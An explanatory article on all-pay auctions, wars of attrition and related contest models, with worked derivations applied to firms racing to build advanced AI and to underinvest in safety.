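# All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition as Models of Technology Races and Safety

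## What the two models describe and what they are asked to explain

All-pay auctions and wars of attrition are models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Both describe rivals who spend money, time or effort on a prize that only one of them can have, and who cannot get back what they spent. In an all-pay auction, the highest spender takes the prize. In a war of attrition, the rivals keep spending until all but one have quit. Economists use the two models to study patents, lobbying and firms that stay in shrinking industries, and biologists use the war of attrition to study animals disputing food or territory. More recently, a small literature has applied such models to firms and states racing to build advanced AI. In that race, unlike in most lobbying, the thing the rivals are building may harm all of them, including the winner.

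Two of the people running that race have said they would like it to be slower. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, shared a stage in Davos on 20 January 2026, in a session documented in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all mental work.) According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis thought a "slightly slower pace" might be good but would need some coordination. Amodei, who expects AGI sooner, asked why the industry could not slow down to Hassabis's timetable, and answered that geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement binding both sides would be very hard to enforce. He said that he and Hassabis could work out the rivalry between the two of them. One of the men closed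 the session by saying that a slower arrival would be better for the world. The Forum's machine-made transcript attributes the remark to Hassabis, but Digital Watch's summary attributes it to Amodei.

In a separate appearance that week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he said, but a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be useless unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards. The journalist Robert Wright, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), pointed out that this is easy to say when nobody expects the other players to agree soon. In September Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk then voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh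 recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

Wright's objection is fair, and it is a reason to look at the incentives rather than the speeches. Game theory shows that, under precisely defined conditions, firms that sincerely want a slower race can still run a fast one.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, are racing to release the same product. They are the *players*, meaning anyone whose choice affects the result, whether a firm, a state or an animal. The *prize* is the market, worth 100 to whichever firm gets it. Whatever a firm spends in the race is a *sunk cost*, because no later decision can recover it.

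Each firm can run a safety test before release. The test costs 6 in staff time and lowers the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points. A disaster would cost each firm 100, whoever caused it, so every percentage point is worth 1 to each of them. Testing also takes time. A firm that tests while its rival does not sees its chance of winning fall from 50 to 40 percent, which moves 10 from the careful firm to the careless one. If both test, the odds stay even. These invented figures give the following gains and losses, measured from the case in which neither firm tests:

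| | Birch tests | Birch skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | Alder 4, Birch 4 | Alder −11, Birch 15 |
| **Alder skips the test** | Alder 15, Birch −11 | Alder 0, Birch 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In the only equilibrium here, both firms skip the test. If Alder alone began testing, its payoff would fall from 0 to −11. Both firms would prefer that both test, but that is not an equilibrium, because either could then raise its payoff from 4 to 15 by skipping its own test.

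Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, in which Alder cuts corners even when it is certain that Birch will not. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, a newsletter report from Davos week, applied the name to Hassabis and Amodei. Their remarks also fit a milder situation, a coordination problem, in which each firm would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. Both men preferred joint restraint to joint racing, as firms do in either structure. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from the same remarks and argue that the coordination problem is the relevant one when the danger is high compared with the profit from pressing on. Firms in a coordination problem need good information about each other and some trust, while firms in a prisoner's dilemma need an outsider who can punish cheating, or a long enough future together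 to punish it themselves.

Some games have no equilibrium in fixed choices. Suppose Alder and Birch compete on spending alone, and the bigger spender wins the prize. If Birch knows that Alder will spend 30, it spends 31 and wins. Alder, foreseeing this, would spend 32 or nothing. A rival can narrowly beat any amount it can predict, at least until the bidding reaches the value of the prize. The equilibrium instead uses *mixed strategies*, plans that pick an action at random with set probabilities so that rivals cannot exploit them. Companies don't literally set their research budgets at random, so the probabilities are usually taken to describe how unsure Birch is, and in equilibrium ought to be, about what Alder will do.

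Danger that builds up over time is measured by a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how to convert a hazard rate into a probability. A hazard of 1 percent a month accumulates to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of disaster within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The result is slightly under 12 percent because a disaster in March rules out a first disaster in April. Hazards from separate sources add together. If Alder's work and Birch's work each contribute 1 percent a month, both firms face a hazard of 2 percent a month, and each controls only half of that hazard. The probability of disaster over a year is then about 21 percent.

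### Four kinds of contest

In economics, a contest is a game in which players try to raise their chance of winning a prize by spending resources they cannot recover. The all-pay auction and the war of attrition are closely related to the lottery contest and the preemption game, and a technology race can resemble any of the four.

| Game | Who pays | What decides the winner | Better to move first or last? |
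|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction | Every player, in full, for its own effort | The highest effort wins for certain | Neither: players choose without seeing each other's effort |
| Lottery contest | Every player, in full, for its own effort | Chance, weighted by effort | Neither, for the same reason |
| War of attrition | Every player, for as long as it stays | Endurance: the last one left wins | Last |
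| Preemption game | Each player that acts; acting early costs more or gives a worse product | Speed: the first to act wins | First |

Suppose Alder is willing to spend 30 on the prize of 100 and Birch is willing to spend 20. In an all-pay auction, Alder wins and nets 70, while Birch loses its 20. In the simplest lottery contest, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so Alder has a 60 percent chance of winning. On average, Alder then nets 30 and Birch nets 20. In a war of attrition, Birch gives up after paying 20. Alder stops paying then too and nets 80, because the winner never has to pay more than the loser was willing to. Formally, a war of attrition is an all-pay auction in which the winner pays the loser's bid.

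The preemption game reverses the war of attrition. Both firms would have a better product if they waited another year, but the first to release takes the market, so each releases early to beat the other. Under ordinary investment theory, a firm should delay when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the race to AGI is an exception to this rule. If a disaster would harm Alder equally whether Alder or Birch caused it, the danger does not affect how Alder compares going first with being beaten.

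The best-known precursor of these models is a party game. In *The Dollar Auction game*, Shubik (1971) had an auctioneer sell a dollar bill to the highest bidder, with the second-highest bidder also paying but getting nothing. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes the point at which one guest has bid 95 cents and another a dollar. The first can quit and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and, if that wins, lose only 5 cents. The bids therefore go past a dollar, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Each guest rightly treats the earlier bid as gone and compares a few more cents with a chance at a dollar, so neither is committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

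Shubik's advice to hold the auction in a large crowd with high spirits was sounder than it may look. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, solved the game in its original form and found no equilibrium in which the auctioneer collects more than a dollar on average. In some equilibria, two bidders escalate until they have spent everything they could have gained. In others, a third bidder repeatedly outbids the top two, and all three keep some of the gain. Guests who regularly pay more than a dollar for a dollar are therefore making mistakes that the theory does not predict.

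The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to model animals that display at each other until one retreats, each using up time and energy. Gordon Tullock's lottery rule of 1980 came from work on rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win a licence, a tariff or some other favour. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole gave the preemption game its modern form in 1985. Partha Dasgupta in 1986 treated competition for a patent as an auction in which every firm pays for its own research, and Arye Hillman and John Riley in 1989 worked out the all-pay auction for lobbyists who value the prize differently. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) applied the all-pay auction to AI. They concluded that only the most competitive teams would enter such a race, and proposed taxes and public procurement to control it.

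### Three ways for a race to go wrong

Critics of technology races complain of at least three different things, and a race can suffer from any one of them without the others.

The oldest complaint is that racers spend too much. If Alder and Birch each spend 50 to win a prize of 100, they have together spent its full value, and both would have done better on average by tossing a coin for it. Economists measure this by rent dissipation, the share of the prize's value that the players together spend trying to win it. The racers bear the loss, and outsiders may even gain if the duplicated research turns out to be useful.

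*Too little safety* is a separate problem, and it can occur even when firms spend very little, because skipping a test saves money. A race that firms win by cutting corners might have low rent dissipation and still be more dangerous than one with higher spending.

Another failure is *stopping too late*. Alder and Birch may spend sensibly and test carefully at every stage, yet still push the technology past the point where the next step brings more danger than profit, because neither will stop while the other continues. The Davos remarks were mainly about this failure and a closely related one, reaching the dangerous stages too soon.

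A policy that fixes one failure may do little to fix another. In Gan's model, three labs racing at full speed face a 75 percent chance of disaster. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the chance to 53.6 percent, while a shared rule on research speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent comes from a worked scenario, and Gan does not offer it as an estimate. The large benefit of slowing down also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge keeps growing while the labs wait. If it did not grow, a slower race would only prolong the exposure to risk.

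### Too little safety compared with what?

Underinvestment in safety means investing less than some benchmark, and the literature uses two. The *joint optimum* is what the players would choose if they could make a binding agreement to maximise their combined payoff. *Society's optimum* also counts everyone else's gains and losses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the joint optimum when it describes a collective action problem in which all companies invest less in safety than they would prefer.

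Alder's test shows why a firm falls short even of that. The test costs Alder 6 in staff time and 10 in lost chances of winning, and Alder's own share of the added safety is worth only 5. For the pair together, the 10 cancels out because Birch gains it, and the added safety is worth 10 because it protects both. The test therefore leaves Alder 11 worse off, even though it leaves the two firms 4 better off combined. Alder has two reasons to skip the test. It wants to win, and part of the danger falls on Birch. With these figures, removing only one of those reasons would not make the test worthwhile for Alder. If the firms agreed to split the prize whoever won, Alder would still face a cost of 6 for a benefit of 5. If Alder had to compensate Birch for the danger Birch bears but the prize still went to the winner, the comparison would be 16 against 10. Gan separates the same two motives for AI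 labs. In his baseline, racing labs pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, whereas the pace that would be best for them jointly would take 69.

Now suppose that a disaster would also cost people outside the industry 1,000. Lowering its probability by 5 percentage points is then worth 10 to the firms and 50 to everyone else, or 60 in all. Society would want any test that achieved this for less than 60, but Alder and Birch would refuse any that cost more than 10, even under a perfectly enforced agreement. An agreement among the racers therefore closes only part of the gap between what they do and what society would want. Even if the racers in a model behave almost as they would at their joint optimum, the race may not be safe enough for everyone else. Most of the AI models leave out losses to outsiders. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster only ends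 the firms' profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they also cared about wider losses.

The joint optimum ignores benefits to outsiders as well as harm to them. Customers, for example, gain when a useful product arrives early and cheaply. If a technology's dangers are small or stay within the industry, an agreement between Alder and Birch to go slowly may be little more than a cartel. Some critics have raised a similar objection to government help for slowing the AI race, warning that it could mainly protect the firms already in front.

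## How much players spend in an all-pay auction

Suppose a prize is worth 10 to Alder and 6 to Birch, both firms know this, and whichever spends more wins. Each firm's spending is its *bid*. Fixed bids cannot be an equilibrium, as Hillman and Samet (1987) proved by checking every case in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*. A firm that can predict its rival's bid does better to narrowly beat it, or to bid zero if outbidding is unprofitable. But if one firm bids zero, a rival with a positive bid could still win by bidding slightly less. Any equilibrium must therefore be in mixed strategies.

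### Deriving the equilibrium

The prize is worth v₁ to Alder and a smaller amount, v₂, to Birch. A firm that randomises must expect the same payoff from every bid it uses, because otherwise it would drop the worse ones.

The highest bid Alder ever makes must equal the highest bid Birch ever makes, because a firm that sometimes bid above its rival's maximum could lower those bids and still be sure of winning. If t is this shared maximum, a firm that bids t wins for certain, which leaves Alder with v₁ − t and Birch with v₂ − t. Each firm must expect the same payoff from every other bid it makes.

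The range of bids starts at zero, because a positive bid below anything the rival would bid is sure to lose and must still be paid. A bid just above zero wins only if the rival has bid exactly zero. The firms cannot both bid exactly zero with positive probability, since either could then gain by bidding slightly more to break the tie. At least one firm therefore almost never wins with its lowest bids, and its expected payoff is zero. That firm must be Birch, because Alder's payoff is the larger of the two whatever t is, and Birch can always avoid a loss by bidding zero. So t equals v₂, Birch's expected payoff is 0 and Alder's is v₁ − v₂.

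The probabilities follow from the payoffs. Let G₁(x) be the probability that Alder bids x or less. If Birch bids x, it wins with probability G₁(x), and its payoff has to be zero:

G₁(x) · v₂ − x = 0, so G₁(x) = x / v₂

Alder therefore bids uniformly between 0 and v₂, meaning that every amount in that range is equally likely. With G₂(x) as the matching probability for Birch, Alder's payoff from any bid x has to be v₁ − v₂:

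G₂(x) · v₁ − x = v₁ − v₂, so G₂(x) = (v₁ − v₂ + x) / v₁

At x = 0 this equals 1 − v₂/v₁, the probability that Birch stays out. When Birch does bid, it also bids uniformly between 0 and v₂. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, give the same formulas, credit the result to Hillman and Riley, and confirm that there is no other equilibrium.

When Alder values the prize at 10 and Birch values it at 6, Alder bids 3 on average. Birch stays out 40 percent of the time and bids 3 on average when it enters, so its overall average is 1.8. It wins half the time when it enters, or 30 percent of the time overall. Its average winnings are therefore 30 percent of 6, or 1.8, which just covers its average bid. Alder wins 7 on average and keeps 4 after paying its average bid of 3. No single bid would earn Alder more. For example, a bid of 1 beats Birch half the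 time and nets 5 − 1 = 4, while a bid of 6 always wins and nets 10 − 6 = 4.

Total spending averages 4.8, less than the prize is worth to either firm. If the firms had agreed to let Alder have the prize, they would have had 10 between them, but the contest leaves them with 4 on average. Spending accounts for 4.8 of the missing 6. The other 1.2 is lost because the firm that values the prize less wins it 30 percent of the time.

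Each firm's bidding depends on its *rival's* value for the prize, because the probabilities of its bids have to leave the rival with nothing to gain by bidding differently. If the prize became worth 20 to Alder, Alder would bid as before, but Birch would stay out 70 percent of the time and total spending would fall to 3.9. Making the prize more valuable to the stronger firm discourages the weaker one without making the stronger one try harder. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used such differences in value to explain why few lobbyists take part in many political contests, and why those few spend little compared with what they could win. These differences are also why a cap on bids can increase total spending, a result from Che and Gale that *Comparing all pay auctions under complete information* discusses.

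A third firm that valued the prize at 5 would not bid. A bid of 3, for example, would beat both Alder and Birch only 35 percent of the time, so the firm would pay 3 to win 1.75 on average. This fits Naudé and Dimitri's conclusion that only the most competitive teams would enter an AI race.

Baye and colleagues point out that the firms could equally differ in ability rather than in how much they want the prize. If the prize is worth 6 to both firms but Alder needs only 60 cents to achieve what costs Birch a dollar, Alder can afford as much effort as a firm with Birch's costs and a prize of 10. The equilibrium is the same in units of effort, but in money each firm now spends 1.8 on average. Together they spend 3.6 on a prize of 6, so rent dissipation is 60 percent.

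### Equal rivals

If n firms all value the prize at v, the same reasoning applies, except that a bid has to beat n − 1 rivals. Let F(x) be the probability that any one firm bids x or less. Every firm's expected payoff is zero, so F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · v − x = 0, and therefore

F(x) = (x / v)^(1/(n−1))

The average bid under this distribution is v/n, so the n firms together spend v on average. Hillman and Samet stress that this holds for any contest with two or more firms. Two equal firms are therefore enough to compete away the whole prize on average, though economists had often assumed that this would happen only if anyone could join the contest.

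The highest bid behaves differently. It is below x only if all n bids are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ, and its average works out at nv/(2n − 1). For a prize of 100:

| Number of firms | Average bid per firm | Median bid | Average total | Average highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 25 | 100 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 6.3 | 100 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 100 | 52.6 |

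Adding rivals spreads the same total spending over more firms and lowers the highest effort. With ten firms, half of all bids are below 0.2, because a firm with nine rivals is unlikely to win and usually makes only a token effort. If the quality of a new technology depends only on how hard the winner worked, a crowded race costs as much as a two-firm race and produces a worse result. This conclusion is weaker if the firms try different ideas, because a tenth firm might find something the other nine missed.

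Identical firms also often spend very different amounts. One may bid 5 and the other 90, even though both follow the same strategy and have the same prospects. The higher bid does not mean that the second firm is more ambitious or better informed.

Identical firms may use different strategies. With three or more equal firms, Baye and colleagues found a continuous range of asymmetric equilibria that earlier authors had missed. Suppose three firms compete for a prize of 100. In one of these equilibria, two firms bid anywhere from 0 to 100, while the third stays out half the time and otherwise bids at least 25. The other two bid more aggressively below 25, which makes small bids unprofitable for the third. In another equilibrium, the third firm never bids. Every firm's expected payoff is still zero, and total spending still averages 100. A capable firm may therefore stay out of a race even if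 it values the prize as much as the firms that enter, and the theory does not determine which firm will stay out.

When one strong firm faces several equal weaker ones, total spending depends on which equilibrium they play. If the prize is worth 200 to the strong firm and 100 to each of two challengers, total spending averages 75 when only one challenger is active and about 72.4 when both use the same strategy. The strong firm wins slightly less often when both are active. Baye and colleagues apply this to a consumer group lobbying against companies that each want a monopoly. The group is the strong player because a monopoly costs consumers more than it earns for the company. If some of the lobbying money is a transfer to officials rather than a real cost to society, society does better when only one company lobbies, because the monopoly is then less likely.

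### When each firm knows only its own value

So far, we have assumed that each firm knows exactly what the prize is worth to its rival. Amann and Leininger (1996) considered this assumption a serious restriction in earlier work on all-pay auctions and analysed two bidders with private information.

In the simplest case, two firms have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose both follow the same rule b, under which a firm with a higher value bids more. A firm with value v could bid as if its value were some other number w. It would then win whenever its rival's value was below w, which has probability w, so its expected payoff would be wv − b(w). The rule is an equilibrium only if the firm does best by setting w equal to its true value. A small increase in w raises the firm's expected winnings at the rate v and its bid at the rate b′(w). The two rates have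 to balance at w = v, so b′(v) = v. Since a firm with value 0 bids nothing, this gives

b(v) = v² / 2

A firm that values the prize at 0.4 bids 0.08, and one that values it at 0.8 bids 0.32. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026), which compares auction formats for traders seeking to profit from the order of blockchain transactions, derives the bidding rule for any number of bidders and any distribution of values. Each bidder offers what it would bid in an ordinary sealed auction, where only the winner pays, multiplied by its chance of winning. Here the ordinary bid would be v/2 and the chance of winning is v, so each firm bids v²/2.

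The average bid is 1/6, so the two firms together spend 1/3 on average. The firm with the higher value wins the prize, and that value averages 2/3, so the firms spend only half of what the prize is worth to the winner. They spend this little because their values differ, and a firm with a high value can bid less when its rival probably has a lower one. On average, their total spending equals the lower of the two values, so their combined profit equals the difference between the values. The winner gains 5/12 on average, and the loser loses 1/12.

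The same two firms would spend slightly less if they could see each other's values before bidding, so secrecy does not explain the saving. The formulas for the two-firm equilibrium imply that they would spend 5/18 on average, or about 0.28, compared with 1/3 when values are private. The weaker firm would know it was weaker and would often stay out.

Private information also offers one way to interpret the randomising in the earlier equilibria. Suppose each firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 99 and 101. The same calculation gives a bid of 0 for a firm with value 99, just under 50 for one with value 100, and 100 for one with value 101. Neither firm randomises, but a tiny difference in value changes the bid so much that each firm sees its rival's bid as almost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Total spending averages 99.7, so dissipation is again nearly full when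 the firms are nearly equal. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that mixed strategies can arise in this way, from small differences between players that their rivals cannot observe.

### Unequal costs

All these results assume that each extra unit of effort costs a firm the same as the last. But one firm may progress cheaply at first and then face rising costs, while another starts slowly but has more room to grow. In *All-Pay Contests*, Siegel (2009) worked out what players earn on average in contests with such differences, without having to find their bidding strategies.

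His result uses a player's *reach*, the highest level of effort at which it would break even if it were certain to win. When there is one prize, the *threshold* is the second-highest reach. In equilibrium, a player's expected payoff is what it would have left after winning with effort at the threshold, or zero if that amount is negative. In the first example, Alder's reach is 10 and Birch's is 6, so the threshold is 6 and Alder's expected payoff is 10 − 6 = 4, as before.

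This shows that the runner-up's capacity limits the leader's profit. When costs are uneven, a more valuable prize can therefore leave the leader worse off. Suppose the prize is worth 6 to both firms and Birch pays 1 for each unit of effort. Alder pays 0.6 per unit for the first 6 units, then 2 per unit because it has run out of cheap electricity. Birch's reach is 6. Matching that would cost Alder 3.6, so Alder expects to make 2.4. If the prize rises to 8, so does Birch's reach. Matching it would now cost Alder 7.6, so Alder's expected profit falls to 0.4. Birch is no better off, and rent dissipation rises from 60 to 95 percent.

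Siegel also shows that the number of players with a positive expected payoff equals the number of prizes. In a race with one prize, at most one firm can expect to make money, however many take part. The amount losers pay does not affect anyone's expected payoff, provided they pay something. If a government promised to refund half of every loser's spending, the firms would change their bids but would be no better off on average.

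Players may spend nothing even when the prize is valuable. In one of Siegel's examples, a firm has such a large head start that catching up would cost its rivals more than the prize is worth, so they do not try and the firm wins without spending anything.

The payoff result requires that exactly one player would break even at the threshold, and that this player's costs are still rising there. When two players tie at the threshold, Siegel constructs an equilibrium in which a third, apparently much weaker player wins almost every time and keeps nearly the whole prize. A slight change in the prize's value to either tied player eliminates that equilibrium. When all the players are identical, each one's expected payoff is zero despite the ties, whatever the shape of their shared cost curve. The full dissipation found for equal rivals therefore does not depend on constant costs.

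### What full dissipation does and does not mean

Dissipation is *full* when the players' combined spending equals the value of the prize on average, though they may spend more or less in any one contest. With two equal firms and a prize of 100, each bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the total exceeds 100 half the time. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1997), in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calculate that this probability falls only to about 0.44 as the number of equal players grows large. Rational firms will therefore quite often spend more in total than the prize is worth, even though no firm bids more than the prize's value.

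Full dissipation usually disappears when the assumptions are relaxed. Hillman and Samet show that players who dislike risk spend less than the prize in total, however many there are. They also consider a minimum outlay, such as a laboratory that a firm must build before it can compete. If two firms compete for a prize of 100 and the minimum is 20, each stays out 20 percent of the time, and average total spending falls to 96. With a very large number of firms, it falls to 80. Economists who study lobbying have long wondered why observed spending is so small compared with the prizes, a puzzle known as the Tullock paradox. Dickson and co-authors list several proposed explanations, including risk aversion, differences in how much the contestants value the prize, and uncertainty about how many contestants there are.

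Full dissipation is also a measure of the players' profits, not a direct measure of waste. In Hillman and Samet's lobbying contests, lost profits and waste are much the same because the spending produces nothing. In a research race, they can differ widely because the work may benefit or endanger outsiders.

All-pay models show that heavy spending is compatible with rational behaviour, but the amount depends on what firms believe the prize is worth. This matters for the popular argument that the AI industry's enormous spending must be rational because the prize is enormous. If several equally capable firms each believe that the winner will earn a trillion dollars, the theory predicts that they will spend close to a trillion dollars between them. They will spend just as much if they are all wrong and the prize is worth a tenth of that, so an observer cannot tell from their budgets whether they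 are right.

In lottery contests, players who overrate their own chances can also spend more in total than the prize is worth if there are enough of them, according to *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025). *Over-dissipation and convergence in rent-seeking experiments* (2012) reports that laboratory subjects often overspend in these contests too.

A large prize also doesn't reliably lead to large spending, because spending depends on how evenly matched the firms are. Firms spend little on a prize of any size if one of them is so far ahead that the others give up. Heavy spending by several firms is better evidence that each thinks it has a real chance of winning than that the prize is as large as they hope.

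Even where the argument is right about the firms, their investors have little reason for optimism. With equal rivals and full dissipation, it is rational for each firm to compete, but its expected profit is zero.

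## When cutting safety is the way to win: who bears the danger

An all-pay auction is not dangerous in itself. The players lose money, and outsiders have no particular reason to mind. Anyone who argues that races make technology unsafe needs further premises, and these often go unstated. Written out, the argument has five:

1. The winner takes most of the prize.
2. Players never recover what they spend on trying to win.
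3. Players put in more effort when the prize is larger.
4. Effort and safety compete, so a player that tries harder to win is less careful.
5. No player bears the whole harm of a disaster that it causes.

Players racing for a large prize will choose less safety than they would choose jointly, and they will fall even further short of what society would choose.

All-pay theory supplies only the first three and does not include safety. The single prize and the sunk spending are rules of the auction. The link between effort and the prize is a result, and it fails when the prize grows only for the stronger of two firms.

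Whether effort and safety compete depends on the product. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the term "safety tax" for the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. The paper allows the tax to be zero or negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In such a market, a bigger prize could lead developers to put more effort into safety. For advanced AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms investing heavily in risk mitigation may fall behind, since a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

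The same report supports the premise about harm. Many of the people an AI system could hurt, such as victims of fake intimate images, are neither its makers nor its customers. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. In a race, some of the harm may also fall on rival firms.

How low safety will go depends on whose carelessness can cause a disaster and who suffers from it, which the five premises leave open. Two invented games show this. In both, Alder and Birch are equally able. Each chooses a level of recklessness x between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice, and its safety is 1 − x. The more reckless firm wins a prize worth 1, and a coin toss settles ties. A disaster destroys the prize and inflicts a loss of d on each firm. Neither firm spends any money.

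### Game A: only the winner can cause a disaster

Suppose that only the winner ever releases its product, so that the probability of disaster is the winner's x. The payoffs are then:

Winner: (1 − x) − dx

Loser: −dx

The loser suffers as much from the disaster as the winner does. The gain from winning at a given level of recklessness, rather than losing to a rival at that level, is therefore 1 − x, which does not depend on d.

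If both firms choose 0.5, each has an even chance of winning. By moving slightly above 0.5, Alder could guarantee a win while adding almost nothing to the danger. It would gain nearly 0.25 however large d is, because it can make the step as small as it likes. Firms have the same incentive to go slightly higher at every shared level below 1. The only equilibrium in fixed choices has both firms at x = 1, where disaster is certain and each firm loses d. Neither firm can then gain by being more careful, because the other would win and cause the disaster anyway. Shared harm cancels out in the same way in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where firms choose when to deploy rather than how much risk to take.

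In Game A, only the winner's recklessness harms anyone, because the loser's product never comes out. Recklessness is therefore a bid that only the winner pays, so Game A is not an all-pay auction. Amann and Leininger would call such a bid a conditional commitment, as opposed to the unconditional commitment of an all-pay bid. In an ordinary auction, two bidders who both know that an object is worth 100 will bid up to 100, and Alder and Birch bid away their safety in the same way. Unlike in an ordinary auction, the winner's payment also hurts the loser. *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers* (Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, 2012) solved a general class of contests with such side effects and applied the solution to research races and lawsuits, among other cases.

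In Game A, safety falls as far as it can even though no player has sunk costs. A race to the bottom therefore doesn't require sunk costs.

The distribution of the harm matters much more. Suppose a court made the winner compensate the loser in full for any disaster. The winner would then bear a cost of 2d and the loser would bear none, so the firms would outbid each other only until winning was worth nothing:

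(1 − x) − 2dx = 0, so x = 1 / (1 + 2d)

With d = 1, the probability of disaster falls from certainty to one in three, and with d = 10 it falls below 5 percent. A disaster does the same total damage as before, but Alder can no longer treat it as a loss it would suffer anyway. This kind of liability works only if the winner survives the disaster with enough money to pay, so it would do little about the very worst outcomes, which are what most worry people about an AI race.

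### Game B: every racer can cause a disaster

Now suppose that each firm's work is dangerous whether or not it wins. A trailing lab could lose control of an experimental system just as the leader could. If Alder chooses x and Birch chooses y, and the two dangers are independent, the probability of avoiding disaster is (1 − x)(1 − y). Alder's payoff is:

(1 − x)(1 − y)(1 + d) − d, if Alder is more reckless

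(1 − x)(1 − y)d − d, if Birch is more reckless

Recklessness now harms a firm even if it loses the race, just as a bidder in an all-pay auction pays even if it loses. Each firm wants to be slightly more reckless than its rival, until it would do better to give up the prize and be perfectly careful. The firms therefore have to randomise how reckless they are.

Let f be the density of Birch's choices, meaning how its probability is spread over the possible levels, and let m be Birch's average safety. Let S(x) be the probability that Birch is less reckless than x and also causes no disaster. Alder's payoff from choosing x is then

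(1 − x)[S(x) + dm] − d

This has to be the same for every x that Alder uses. At x = 0, Alder never wins, so S(0) = 0 and the payoff is dm − d. Setting the two expressions equal gives

S(x) = dm · x / (1 − x)

Each small increase in x raises S at the rate (1 − x)f(x), because Birch avoids disaster with probability 1 − x when it chooses x. Differentiating therefore gives the density:

f(x) = dm / (1 − x)³

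When Alder chooses t, the highest level of recklessness used, Birch is always less reckless, so S(t) = m. This requires dt = 1 − t, so t = 1/(1 + d). The density must integrate to 1 between 0 and t, which gives m(1 + 2d)/(2d) = 1. Average safety, m, is therefore 2d/(1 + 2d), and each firm's expected payoff, dm − d, is −d/(1 + 2d).

| Cost of a disaster to each firm (d) | Highest recklessness used | Average safety | Probability of disaster | Expected payoff per firm |
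|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 75% | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 56% | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 9% | −0.48 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1% | −0.50 |

An older result confirms the case d = 0.5, where the density is 1/(4(1 − x)³) between 0 and 2/3. Hilhorst and Appert-Rolland (2017), in *Mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium for a discontinuous symmetric N-player game*, give the same density as the solution to a duel that Dresher formulated in 1961. Each duellist picks a risk of being eliminated, and if both survive, the one who took the greater risk wins.

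A more harmful disaster now makes both firms more careful, but it does not make them better off. If they both chose zero recklessness and tossed a coin for the prize, each would expect to gain 0.5. In equilibrium, each expects a loss, which grows towards 0.5 as disasters become more harmful. A firm in an ordinary all-pay auction can avoid any loss by bidding zero, but in Game B it would still be exposed to its rival's recklessness. That recklessness averages 1/(1 + 2d), so the careful firm expects to lose d/(1 + 2d), the same as if it raced. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar in a model of AI firms, which race above a critical market size even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

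Game B has another equilibrium, in which both firms choose x = 1, because if Birch is certain to cause a disaster, Alder's choice makes no difference. This equilibrium disappears if the technology caps recklessness at, say, 0.99. With d = 1 and Birch at the cap, Alder does better by being perfectly careful, which gives it a small chance of escaping disaster. In Game A, both firms would stay at the cap however large d was.

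Adding competitors to Game B makes each firm more careful, but not by enough to offset the larger number of firms. The same derivation for n firms gives an average safety of nd/(1 + nd). With d = 1, average recklessness falls from 33 percent with two firms to 9 percent with ten, while the probability of disaster rises from 56 to 61 percent. Gan finds the same pattern in his AI scenario when every new lab brings its own hazard. Each lab may put a smaller share of its computing power into research, but the total danger rises. In the many-player version of Dresher's duel, by contrast, players become bolder as their number grows, and with ten of them the average risk of elimination reaches 77 percent. Elimination is no worse for a duellist than any other defeat, and a cautious player among ten is very likely to be defeated anyway.

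### Is shared harm necessary?

Players can take too much risk even when nobody else suffers from their failures. *A Game of Competition for Risk* (Abraham, 2023) studies firms that attract customers by risking their own collapse, such as banks that raise deposit rates or insurers that cut premiums. A firm that fails pays a penalty, and its rival takes the market if it survives. The equilibrium density is again a constant divided by (1 − x)³.

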